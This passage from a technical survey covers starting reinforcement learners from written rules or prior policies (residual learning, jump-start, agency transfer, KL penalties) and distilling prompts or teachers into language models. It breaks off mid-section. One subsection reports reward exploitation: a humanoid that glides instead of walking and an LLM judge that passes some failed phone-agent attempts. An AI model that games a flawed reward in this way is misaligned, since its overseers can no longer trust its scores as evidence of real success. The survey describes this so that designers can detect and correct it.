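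Learning can go wrong even from a good base policy. Iavorskaia and colleagues compared their human-assisted method with residual learning without human help, on five tasks with a real robot arm. Cloning 100 demonstrations per task gave 60% to 92% success, but the unassisted learner, which also began with 100 demonstrations per task, succeeded in at most 4% of attempts after up to 45 minutes of training. The human-assisted method reached 88% to 100%. Most of the benefit came from training the network to copy the person's corrections. Without this part of the training, success on the easy peg insertion fell from 100% to 20%. These results provide little evidence about written rules, since both the base policy and the corrections came from people operating the robot.

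### Jump-start reinforcement learning

Residual learning produces a network that cannot act alone. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the existing policy only for the first part of each episode:

π = π_guide for steps 1 to h, and π_learner from step h + 1 onwards.

At first, h is about the number of steps the guide needs to finish the task, and it then falls to zero in stages. For a robot that fetches a bottle, the guide would at first bring the gripper to the bottle, and the learner would only have to close the gripper. Once the learner could do that, the guide would stop earlier, and the learner would also have to reach for the bottle. A stage ends when the learner's recent average score is close enough to its best so far.

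The guide can be any program that chooses actions and does better than random play. It does not have to provide probabilities or estimates of future reward, and the trained policy runs without it.

The theoretical argument starts from a combination lock, which is a task with one rewarded sequence and two actions per step. Random play needs about 2ᴴ episodes to find the sequence, where H is the number of steps. With a guide, Uchendu and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall from the best return after T episodes is at most of the order of

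C · H^(5/2) · S^(1/2) · A / T^(1/2),

where S is the number of states the guide may visit at a step and A is the number of actions. C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state at a given step and how often the guide does.

This requirement is weaker than the usual coverage ratio, which also compares actions. A driver who passes through every town on the best route, but always takes the toll road between them, has C = 1 even though every choice of road is wrong. A guide can therefore be useful even if its actions are poor, as long as it reaches the right states.

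The proof treats each stage as a single new decision, which the learner practises in the states that the guide reaches. The learner's error in the states that the best policy would visit is at most C times its error in the states that the guide reaches. The proof then uses the performance difference lemma to add up these errors over all H steps.

Suppose the guide is still on the lock's correct path at least half the time at every step, so C = 2. There are two states per step, on the path and off it. For a shortfall of 0.5, the bound gives about 128·H⁵ episodes, ignoring constants. At 32 steps, this equals the 2ᴴ episodes for random play. At 50 steps, it is about 40 billion, compared with 10¹⁵ for random play, but at 20 steps it exceeds the number for random play. The formula is therefore useful for showing how the difficulty grows on long tasks, but much less useful for planning a training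 run.

It also applies to a simplified version of the method, which explores only at the handover step and keeps all later steps fixed. Methods that explore systematically avoid exponential growth without any guide, but they must estimate their own uncertainty, which is hard with neural networks and camera images.

In the experiments, an ant-like robot had to cross a maze, and a robot arm had to grasp either any object or a specified one. The arm's scores are success rates in per cent. The learners without jump-start had the same data as those with it.

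| Task | Data used to train the guide | Without jump-start | With jump-start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, fixed goals | 10,000 steps | 0.1 | 16.7 |
| Medium maze, fixed goals | 100,000 steps | 32.8 | 86.7 |
| Medium maze, fixed goals | 1 million steps | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| Any object | 20 demonstrations | 0 | 91 |
| Any object | 2,000 demonstrations | 92 | 93 |
| Specified object | 20 demonstrations | 29 | 54 |
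| Specified object | 2,000 demonstrations | 15 | 52 |

Jump-start helped most when data were scarce. Policies cloned from 20 demonstrations grasped any object in 19% of attempts and the specified object in 5%, but policies trained with them as guides succeeded in 91% and 54%. This suggests that rough written rules may also be useful guides. However, jump-start didn't help on some tasks with a simulated hand. With the full dataset for opening a door, it scored 28.5, compared with 50.2 without it.

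Uchendu and colleagues allow for scripted guides but tested only learned ones. The guide closest to a rough written rule was trained by reinforcement learning to pick up any object. It picked up the specified object only 5% of the time, by chance, but a learner with this guide still did much better at picking up that object than one with no guide. A script that grasps the nearest object might serve the same purpose.

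Choosing the handover step at random in each episode gave similar final results on the grasping tasks, although learning was slower at first. This suggests that reaching useful states matters more than the order in which the learner practises them. A guide that never reaches those states can hinder learning. One that stands still in a maze, for example, wastes training time until the last stage.

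Some rules are better at finishing a task than at starting it. In *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020), the learner acts first and an existing policy completes the episode. The reward earned after the switch shows how good a state the learner had reached.

The MAMBA method can use several existing policies at once. Let f(s) be the highest return that any of these policies would earn from state s. Choosing the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected f of the next state provably does at least as well as every one of the policies, from every state. In practice, the learner has to estimate these returns. The method could suit rules from several people who each understand a different part of the task, provided that at least one set of rules can earn a reward from the states the learner reaches.

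### Agency transfer

A learner that takes over completely after step h can fail often while it is still learning. Bolychev and colleagues instead choose between the two policies at every step. Both policies propose an action, and the program carries out the learner's if

Q(s, a_learner) ≥ Q† + ν or U ≤ p·λᵏ.

The learner acts when the critic's estimate of the return clearly exceeds the benchmark, and sometimes by chance, mostly early in the episode. Otherwise it carries out the written policy's action. Q is the critic's estimate, and Q† is the benchmark, which is the last estimate in this episode to pass the first test. The margin ν is 0.01, U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and k is the number of steps since the episode began.

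Between episodes, a schedule raises p and λ until both equal 1. From then on the learner takes every action, and the finished network works alone. In the experiments, both values reached 1 after 2.7 million of 3 million steps. On one task, they started at p = 0.8 and λ = 0.995, so random selection gave the learner about 160 of the 1,500 steps in an episode.

The method is meant for a written policy that is "functional", which has a precise definition here. From every starting state, the policy must reach the goal region and stay there with probability at least 1 − ε:

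P(distance to the goal → 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

It may be slow or wasteful. The cart-position rule for cart-pole is probably not functional, because it does not stop the pole from falling.

Bolychev and colleagues prove that, while λ is below 1, the combination of the two policies is also functional if episodes have no time limit and the critic's estimates have an upper bound. Each time the learner passes the critic test, the benchmark rises by at least ν, so the learner can pass only a limited number of times. The random test also lets the learner act only a limited number of times, because its probability shrinks at every step. Eventually the written policy acts alone and brings the system to the goal.

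A real episode may end before that point. If the critic's estimate can rise by 100 points and the margin is 0.01, the learner can take up to 10,000 actions, but the episode has only 1,500 steps. Bolychev and colleagues therefore present the theorem as an explanation of their results, not as a guarantee.

Both tests used simple hand-written controllers in simulation. In one, an underwater vehicle had to reach a target, and its controller drove it straight through a contaminated zone to get there. In the other, a wheeled robot had to collect a moving treasure before going to a goal, and its controller ignored the treasure. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each method succeeded after the written controller was phased out, averaged over ten runs. The first number in each pair is for TD3 and the second for SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

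| Method | Vehicle reached target | Robot reached goal | Robot collected treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written controller alone | 100 | 100 | 17.3 |
| Agency transfer | 99.2 / 99.5 | 94.1 / 85.1 | 99.8 / 99.6 |
| Residual learning, controller still running | 95.6 / 99.1 | 76.2 / 66.6 | 99.3 / 98.9 |
| No written controller | 76.4 / 90.3 | 31.7 / 11.0 | 99.9 / 99.8 |

The vehicle also learned to avoid the contaminated zone. Its deepest intrusion averaged 0.54 units with the written controller and at most 0.01 with agency transfer.

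These are the most direct results for someone who has a working controller and no demonstrations. Every learner found the treasure, so the written controller was not needed for that, but it kept the robot reaching the goal while it learned something new. Even so, the learned policies missed the goal in 6% to 15% of episodes, while the original controller never missed it. Judging by this task, residual learning is also unsuitable where missing the goal would have serious consequences, and it may be better to keep the original controller.

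Bolychev and colleagues chose the two tasks to suit their method. Both have clear goals and controllers that are easy to write, so the method's advantage over residual learning may be smaller on other tasks. Removing the controller too early, or relying on the learner too much at the start, also led to worse results.

Before removing the controller, a designer can estimate how much less reliably the learner will settle near the goal without it. The designer runs the system with and without the controller from the same starting states and measures the largest distance between the two runs' states in each pair. Δ is the average of these distances. If the combined system settles within a distance d of the goal with probability 1 − ε, then for any δ > 0 the learner alone settles within d + δ with probability at least 1 − ε − Δ/δ. With Δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that probability is at most 10 percentage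 points below 1 − ε.

### A penalty for leaving the written policy

A fourth approach lets the learner choose every action but penalises it for departing from the written policy. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | s) · log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)],

where π_ref is the written policy, or reference. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. At each step, the learner's reward falls by β times the divergence, and β sets how strongly the rules count against the reward.

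Suppose that in some state the rules push left 90% of the time. A learner that pushes left half the time has a divergence of 0.51, and one that pushes left 10% of the time has a divergence of 1.76. For a single decision, the best compromise between reward and penalty is

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β),

where Q(s, a) is the return after action a. Pushing right must therefore be worth 2.2β more than pushing left before the learner does both equally often. If the rules push left 99% of the time, the difference must be 4.6β. If they always push left, the penalty for ever pushing right is infinite, and the learner can never correct the rule.

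Written rules therefore need some randomness before they can act as a reference. The program must also be able to calculate the probability of each action. The network needs the reference only during training.

The penalty uses the written policy much like an oracle, comparing the learner with the rules in every state the learner visits. Like a reward inferred from flawed rules, it can reinforce their mistakes. Subtracting β times the divergence is the same as adding β·log π_ref(a | s) and a bonus for randomness to the reward. With no other reward, these two terms would make the written policy optimal, even where its rules are wrong. A designer who expects such mistakes can lower β towards zero during training.

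For continuous actions, the penalty can be simpler. If both policies add normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation σ, and their average actions differ by a_res, the KL divergence is ‖a_res‖²/(2σ²). Penalising the squared size of a residual correction, as Iavorskaia and colleagues do, is therefore closely related to a KL penalty. They did not test their method without this term, so its contribution is unknown. KL penalties are best known from language models, where the reference is a trained network, so results there are weak evidence about how well the penalties work with hand-written rules.

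### Choosing a method

The form of the actions limits which methods can be used, as does whether the written policy can run after training. A controller that relies on information available only in a simulator, such as the exact friction of the floor, can still guide training by jump-start or agency transfer. Residual learning would need that information on the real robot too, because it keeps using the controller after training.

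The choice among the remaining options depends on what the written policy does well. If it almost solves the task, a correction may be enough. If it only gets close to the reward, jump-start makes better use of it. With any of these methods, the critic usually begins untrained and can undo a good start.

| Method | What the written policy must provide | Needed after training? | Best suited to | Tests with hand-written policies |
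|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules built into the network | A decision tree over meaningful inputs, with a fixed list of actions | No, the network contains the rules | Short strategies that people can state as checks | Yes: simple control tasks and StarCraft II |
| Residual learning | A continuous action at every step | Yes | A good controller that needs adjustment | Yes: robot assembly, humanoid walking and two simulated navigation tasks |
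| Jump-start | Actions that lead to useful states | No | Late rewards, and rules that are good at the start of a task | No, only learned guides |
| Agency transfer | An action in every state, and recovery from the learner's mistakes | No | A controller that reaches the goal in a wasteful way | Yes: two simulated navigation tasks |
| KL penalty | A probability above zero for every action worth trying | No | Rules that are roughly right in most states | Best known with trained references |

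## How a good start is lost in training

A learner that starts with a good policy can end up performing worse than the rules that policy came from. This can happen in the first few thousand training steps or much later. The training curve, which plots average return against training steps, often indicates the cause.

### The early drop

In *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies*, Uchendu and Xiao (2022) showed why jump-start reinforcement learning was needed before they tested it. They trained a policy for an ant-like robot in a maze, then continued training it with a new critic that started from random values. The robot's performance fell at once and did not recover.

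Many algorithms with a critic judge an action by its estimated advantage,

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the step and V is the critic's estimate of the return from the current state s or the next state s′. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a task gives a reward only at the end, r is zero at nearly every step, so the advantage is just the difference between two of the critic's estimates.

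In the task with 20 steps and one rewarded sequence, suppose a policy is right 90% of the time at each step. After the right action at step 5, the true value of the next state is about 0.2, and after a wrong action it is zero. An untrained critic might estimate these values as −0.1 and 0.3, and the update would then make the wrong action more likely. The error doesn't average out quickly, because the critic gives much the same wrong estimate every time the state comes up.

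The damage to the policy then makes it harder for the critic to learn. If the policy's chance of choosing the right action at each step falls from 90% to 70%, successes fall from one in 8 episodes to one in 1,250. By the time the critic evaluates the policy accurately, the policy almost always fails.

Recovery is easier when every step gives some reward. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate an expert, then continued training them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In two simulated walking tasks, the return fell below the expert's early on, but both policies reached their target after about 190,000 steps.

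The scale of the critic's errors matters too. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains a language model to operate phone apps, with returns between 0 and 1. It reports that a randomly initialized critic, whose estimates could fall outside this range, made the policy collapse immediately. Starting the critic's estimates at 0.1 prevented this. A plausible reason is that a constant critic cancels out of the advantage until the episode ends, so the first updates depend only on real successes and failures.

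### Giving the critic a start

The usual remedy is to run the starting policy and train the critic on the results before changing the policy. This takes little effort when the policy is a set of written rules.

Kernbach and colleagues ran their cloned policy, recorded the return that followed each state, and fitted the critic to those returns. They used the clone's returns instead of the expert's because the clone makes its own mistakes. Over 15 simulated tasks, pretraining the critic as well as the policy reduced the steps needed to reach the target by 31% on average, compared with pretraining only the policy. It reduced the steps from 191,000 to 56,000 on one walking task, but it did not help on three tasks.

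Time limits can distort these returns. In cart-pole with γ = 0.99, an upright pole has a return of about 99 at the start of a full episode but less than 10 with ten steps left, even if the state is identical. Kernbach and colleagues let the recorded episodes run past the normal limit, which saved another 10% of steps.

Another option is to hold the policy fixed for a while during practice and train only the critic. *HuMBLE* (2026), a project on humanoid walking, does this for 5,000 iterations, then lowers the learning rate so that later updates don't erase the robot's style of movement.

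However, a separate critic phase can do harm in residual learning. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with SAC on simulated robot tasks in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* When training began with no data from the base policy, the learner failed completely at inserting a peg. With 20,000 recorded steps from the base policy, the critic's estimates stayed close to the true returns and the learner succeeded. Adding random noise to the recorded actions didn't help, and one kind of noise made learning collapse on the peg task.

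They then tried training only the critic on these recordings before letting the correction change. This never helped and often slowed learning. SAC rewards randomness by adding the term −α log π(a | s) to the critic's targets, where α sets the size of the bonus. At the start, the correction is almost always zero, so log π is very large and the term becomes a heavy penalty. The critic learned this penalty instead of the task's reward. Leaving the term out during the warm-up avoided the problem, but the critic then had to learn a different quantity once normal training began.

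PPO's critic targets don't contain this term, which is probably why critic pretraining worked for Kernbach and colleagues. With SAC and a residual policy, it is better to put the recordings in the replay buffer and train both parts together.

Ma and colleagues found a second problem with critics in residual learning. When corrections are scaled down to a tenth, changing them barely alters the critic's input, so the critic distinguishes poorly between good and bad ones. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic, roughly doubled its sensitivity to the correction. Normalising the policy network as well did not help. With the remedies for both problems, the learner reached 90% success on the peg task about six times as fast as the strongest earlier residual method. The base policies for the peg task and two others were cloned from motion-planning or control programs, so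 these results are fairly relevant to written policies.

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialized critics on six robot tasks, starting from the same policy. Pretraining the critic gave little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. A pretrained critic estimates the old policy's return, but improving the policy requires estimates for a better one. The random critics probably did little damage because the learner could make only limited changes to the base policy's actions and had expert data in its memory from the start.

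*S3AC* (2026) gives an example of the mismatch in language models. Only 5% of the starting model's very long answers were correct, compared with 62% later in training. A critic that has seen only the early answers will undervalue long ones. Pretraining the critic on answers from models of different strengths sped up learning and improved the final result.

Dong and colleagues also made the data more varied by pooling recordings from several policies trained on the same demonstrations, which improved performance by 26% over ordinary critic pretraining. This doesn't contradict the result with random noise, because each of these policies was trained to do the task. Someone with written rules could similarly run earlier drafts of the rules alongside the final version, though none of these studies tested that.

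### When the learner copies flawed rules

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, tested what happens when part of a written policy doesn't work. They used four grid tasks from MiniGrid:

- In Empty, the agent has to reach a goal square.
- In Unlock, it has to fetch a key and open a door.
- In UnlockPickup, it must also drop the key and pick up a box in the next room.
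- In BlockedUnlockPickup, it first has to clear an object away from the door.

The agent gets a reward only for completing the task, and it sees only a 7-by-7 area around it.

The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the rules in RLang, a language for giving task knowledge to reinforcement learning agents. The prompt contained RLang's documentation, example programs, a description of the task and sometimes a strategy in words. The model wrote checks, such as whether there is a key directly ahead, and if-then rules that used them. Kadkol and Wong ran each program and told the model in plain language what had gone wrong. The Empty task needed no corrections, and BlockedUnlockPickup needed about six. Kadkol and Wong describe the human effort as effectively zero, which is a little too low because someone had to watch the failures and explain them.

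The learner was DQN, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action and usually picks the action with the highest value. Kadkol and Wong's first method trained these values on successful episodes in which the rules chose the actions. During practice, the agent also followed the rules for a quarter of its actions at first, and for 2.5% after the first fifth of training. This sped up early learning on all four tasks. On the three tasks with objects, DQN without the rules stayed near zero for most of training.

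The study of faulty rules started with a fault-free version of the rules for UnlockPickup, which could read the full state and was divided into eight sub-skills.

| Sub-skill | When the rule applies | Broken in some tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the key | No key, door closed, key not directly ahead | Yes |
| Pick up the key | No key, door closed, key directly ahead | Yes |
| Go to the door | Holding the key, door closed | Yes |
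| Open the door | Closed door directly ahead | Yes |
| Go to a place to drop the key | Holding the key, door open, not yet there | No |
| Drop the key | Holding the key, door open, at that place | No |
| Go to the box | Not holding the box | Yes |
| Pick up the box | Box directly ahead, not holding it | No |

Replacing a sub-skill's action with random actions broke that sub-skill. Breaking the five sub-skills one at a time and in pairs gave 15 faulty policies.

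Learners that copied these policies by the first method mostly started with high returns, but their returns fell to near zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. When one sub-skill was broken, returns recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7 by 2 million steps. Kadkol and Wong attribute the fall to new updates overwriting the copied behaviour before the learner found a way around the broken part.

Their second method, value warm start, tells the learner which states are promising without telling it which actions to take:

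1. Run the rules for 200 episodes and keep all of them, including failures.
2. Clone the rules into a network that sees only what the learner will see.
3. Run the clone for another 200 episodes and record the return that follows each observation.
4. Train a critic V to predict these returns.
5. Start DQN with Q(s, a) = V(s) for every action.

The learner starts with no preferred action, so its return is near zero at first. Suppose V is 0.3 without the key and 0.5 with it. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the first full update sets the value of picking up the key to about 0.5 and the value of standing still to about 0.3. The learner can therefore discover useful actions quickly, including ones the rules never prescribed.

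Value warm start avoided the collapse and reached a return of about 0.9 within 0.5 million steps for most policies with one broken sub-skill. The rules alone still earned about 0.88 when the broken sub-skill was picking up the key or opening the door, because the agent was already in the right place and soon took the correct action at random. When the agent walked to the door at random, the rules earned about 0.56, but the learner improved almost as quickly.

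Finding the box remained hard. With this sub-skill broken, the rules earned only about 0.2, and the learner caught up with the others only near the end of training. When the walk to the door was also broken, the learner was the slowest of all and levelled off at around 0.6. A likely reason is that no other rule leads the agent to the box, so few episodes earn a reward and the critic has little to learn from.

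These results make value warm start a good choice for rules with known gaps, but they don't show exactly why it works. Besides not copying actions, it uses failed episodes and trains on complete returns, and either change could have helped. All 15 faulty policies were for the same task. Random actions are also easier to recover from than a person's faulty rule, which is more likely to send the agent to the same wrong place every time. The ProLoNet tests had a similar limitation, because negated parameters are an unrealistic kind of mistake.

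### Held too close to the rules

Later in training, the return may level off just above the score of the written policy. One possible cause is that the penalty for departing from that policy is still at full strength. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a fixed imitation penalty prevents the learner from reaching the best policy whenever the imitated actions are not the best ones.

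In the paper's test case, the best action is (0, 0) and the imitated actions are centred on (2, 2). An action's value is minus its squared distance from (0, 0). If the learner maximises λ times this value, minus the squared distance from (2, 2), it settles on (2, 2)/(1 + λ), which is (1, 1) when λ = 1 and (0.2, 0.2) when λ = 9. More training doesn't bring it closer to (0, 0). The paper's remedy is to stop imitating an action when the critic's estimates rise more clearly towards the learner's own choice.

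In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a hand-written lane-changing controller and instead lower the penalty during training. They warn that a learner tied to fixed rules throughout training can fail when a sudden obstacle requires it to break them.

A learner can also lose a good start if it keeps imitating after the original policy is removed. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied learners that no longer had their original data and instead kept cloning their own recent actions. This quickly erased the pretrained behaviour and made the actions less varied. Freezing the pretrained model worked much better. Written rules avoid the problem as long as the program is still available.

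### States the rules never reach

If the return stays near zero from the beginning, the rules may never bring the agent to one of the states the task requires. Kadkol and Wong wrote one deliberately bad policy for UnlockPickup that reacted only to the square directly ahead and didn't check whether the agent was carrying the key. Learners that started from it had almost no return for 0.5 million steps and levelled off near 0.1. Learners that started from either of two better policies began at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

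A reward can also discourage the learner from reaching the missing state on its own. In Zhang and colleagues' driving task, two slow vehicles trap the car. One reliable way out is to brake, change lanes behind one of them and then overtake. But the reward for speed falls from 1 at 15 metres per second to 0.2 at 12.5 and zero at 5, so braking lowers the reward at first. With their discount factor of 0.8, a reward ten steps away counts for 11% of its value. Their controller carries out the manoeuvre anyway, so besides the penalty, it supplies extra training data that show the learner what follows.

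The designer can revise the rules, start some simulated episodes in the missing state, or do both. Lowering the penalty for departing from the rules won't help much if random exploration is very unlikely to reach that state.

### Learning that exploits a flaw in the reward

Return can also rise while a policy learns unwanted behaviour. The humanoid trained without a controller learned to glide across the floor. It moved in the same speed range as the one that took ordinary steps, and someone looking only at its return would not have noticed the problem.

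Automatic judges create similar risks. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, a language model decides whether the phone agent has completed its task. On English-language tasks, about one in ten attempts that the standard version of the judge passed were failures. *Darwin Mobile Agent* doesn't report that the agent exploited these errors. But if one kind of failure always passes, training will make it more common, because the learner gets the same reward for it as for a real success.

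Keeping the learner close to its starting policy only partly limits this loss. *ARMOR* (2026) tested KL penalties on a language model after further training had begun to harm it. Training with a penalty weight of 0.1 still became unstable after a short improvement, while a weight of 1 suppressed useful changes along with harmful ones. If the reward is wrong, someone has to correct it and should restart training from a policy saved before the problem appeared.

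### What to log and when to stop

The designer should save the results of test episodes run with the written policy before training. These results provide the score to beat and true returns for checking the critic.

Ma and colleagues measure the critic's error as |Q(s, a) − G|, where a is the base policy's action and G is the return that followed. They prefer this to the temporal-difference error, which many programs log by default. The temporal-difference error only compares the critic's estimates with the critic's later estimates. With γ = 1 and no reward until the end, a critic that gives every state a value of 5 has no temporal-difference error until the last step, even if the true values are all below 1. Once the learner has moved away from the base policy, the same check should use the learner's episodes.

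For residual learning, it also helps to log how much the correction changes the critic's value estimate, |Q(s, a_base + λ·a_res) − Q(s, a_base)|. If this difference stays near zero, the critic may not be able to distinguish the corrected action from the base action. If it grows while the true return does not, the critic is probably overestimating.

The other quantities are simpler: how often the learner departs from the rules, how many episodes reach each necessary state, and a measure of success that isn't part of the reward. The success measure also needs care. Zhang and colleagues count an episode as a success even if the car crashes after overtaking, so they report collisions separately.

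| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Return falls in the first updates, and the critic's estimates are far from the true returns | Untrained critic | Restore the starting policy and give the critic data from it |
| Return starts high and collapses much later | Learner copied the values of flawed actions | Restart with a value warm start |
| Return levels off near the rules' score, and the learner rarely departs from them | Penalty too strong | Reduce it gradually |
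| Return stays near zero, and no episode reaches a necessary state | Gap in the rules | Add a rule or start episodes there |
| Return rises while the separate measure of success falls | Flaw in the reward | Stop and correct the reward |

Small tests can give false alarms. With 30 episodes and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate can easily be off by 18 percentage points. With 100 episodes, the margin is about 10 points. A designer should repeat a test with a surprising result before acting on it, unless the learner controls a real machine that could cause damage.

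Learners sometimes recover from a drop if training continues, as Kernbach and colleagues' walkers did and Kadkol and Wong's copying learners did in part. But by the time the copying learners hit their low point, most of the single-fault runs with a value warm start had already reached 0.9. Restarting is probably quicker than waiting if the return is well below the rules' score, successes have almost disappeared and the critic is still inaccurate.

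A run that has levelled off can stop once the designer has ruled out the causes in the table. The program should save the policy at every test, because the last one may not be the best. The designer should also check the best score on new episodes, because luck can inflate it. If a policy's true success rate is 50% throughout, the highest score from 20 tests of 100 episodes each will be about 59%. The designer should run the written policy on the same new episodes, and can keep it if the learned policy doesn't beat it.

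## Written instructions and demonstrations in language models

Developers of language models also choose between recordings, oracles and written rules. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy gives a probability to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to make a set of example answers as probable as possible. This is behaviour cloning, and it has the same weakness because the model later has to continue text it wrote itself.

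### A teacher model as the oracle

A person could hardly label every token of a long answer, but a stronger model can do it in one pass. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, use the term on-policy distillation for training in which a teacher model guides a student on text that the student has generated. The simplest version, described in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, has four steps:

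1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Each token earns a reward of log π_teacher − log π_student.
4. Reinforcement learning makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. The average reward is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The penalties fall on the tokens that begin this mistaken reasoning, and not on the wrong answer at the end, because the answer follows predictably from the text before it.

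Thinking Machines, an AI company, cites DAgger as an inspiration for its method. Both methods consult the expert about states the learner has reached, but DAgger's expert names the right action, while Thinking Machines' teacher only scores the token the student chose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a richer signal, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token it could have chosen. DeepSeek found this more stable and used it to merge more than ten specialised teachers into one model.

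On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning on final answers. The Qwen3 developers raised a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours. However, this saving assumes a good teacher already exists. DeepSeek trained its teachers with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it still needed rewards at an earlier stage.

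### DAgger for software agents

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) returned to labels that name an action. Their agents fix bugs in real software projects, and each action is a whole turn in which the agent reasons and then issues a command. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model.

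Training took five rounds of 512 tasks each. On every turn, a random draw determined whether the teacher or the student acted. The teacher took all the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three. Whichever model acted, the program recorded what the teacher would have done, and the student trained on these labels with the ordinary fine-tuning loss. In a second version, the student began each task and the teacher finished it.

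The table shows the share of tasks that each student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student begins, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
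| DAgger-style mixture of turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger-style method solved 17 or 18 more of the 466 test tasks than on-policy distillation. This gap is fairly small, though the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because GRPO had only 293 training tasks and the other methods had 2,338. Still, GRPO's poor result is unsurprising, because the students rarely succeeded at the start.

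Ordinary DAgger gradually hands control to the student, but here the teacher always took at least 60% of the turns. At that rate, the chance that the student takes any particular ten turns in a row is about one in 10,000, so the data rarely show where a long series of its mistakes leads. Li, Qiang and colleagues kept the teacher involved because weak students often reach hopeless states early, where labels are of little use. Even so, when the smaller student later acted alone, its choices differed from the teacher's about 20% less than after ordinary fine-tuning.

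Standard on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, but the method also works with a teacher that returns only text, as many commercial models do. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) lists corrections, critiques and preferences as other feedback that a text-only teacher can give.

### A better score does not make a better teacher

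Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and used its own earlier version as its teacher. The student lost all its gains. It fell to about the same level with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

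The two teachers apparently made very similar choices in the states that the student reached, so the student gained nothing from copying the one with the higher score, the larger teacher. Teachers with further reinforcement learning produced much larger gains, so here too the improvement came from a reward. Li, Zuo and colleagues also found that the teacher's feedback became less reliable later in long answers, which may limit the method on long tasks.

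One remedy is to give the student its own reward. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash can combine the teachers' scores with a reward for the outcome.

### Training a prompt into the model

For a language model, a written policy is a text that describes how the model should behave, such as a prompt, a specification or a constitution. A model that reads the text and follows it is a callable policy. Developers can use this instructed model to write or grade answers, then train a model on the results so that it doesn't need the text.

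Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation for this purpose. They wanted a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that didn't need a long prompt before every conversation. They trained a copy of the model to minimise

KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)),

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model with the prompt and p_θ is the copy without it. This is different from fine-tuning on the prompt. If C is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model that has just read C expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on C becomes more familiar with counting, but it doesn't expect a new text to begin with 64.

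On many tests the copy did about as well as the prompted model, although human raters preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time. But the prompt was itself a set of demonstrations. Two of the researchers wrote its 14 invented conversations, which totalled 4,600 words. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, probably by drawing on what they had already learned about how a polite and helpful character behaves.

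In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a student model answers without the prompt while a teacher that sees the prompt scores each token. The paper tests this with prompts for medical questions and for safety classification. On the medical questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.4% without the prompt and 66.4% with it. Ordinary context distillation raised the score to 71.0%, and the on-policy version to 76.3%.

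One possible reason the student beat the teacher it copied is that it trained on many questions from the same dataset, and so made fewer formatting errors and other random mistakes. The result doesn't show that the student gained medical knowledge that the teacher lacked.

In another experiment, the models wrote the text themselves, as lists of lessons from their own attempts. In Frozen Lake, a game where the player must cross a grid without falling into holes, a small model's success rate rose from 6.3% to 26.5% with randomly chosen lessons. It rose to 38.3% when the researchers tested many sets of lessons and kept the highest-scoring one, using the score as a reward for choosing between written policies.

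### Constitutions and specifications

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* in 2022. Their method uses a short list of principles, the constitution, in two stages. The first stage produces example answers:

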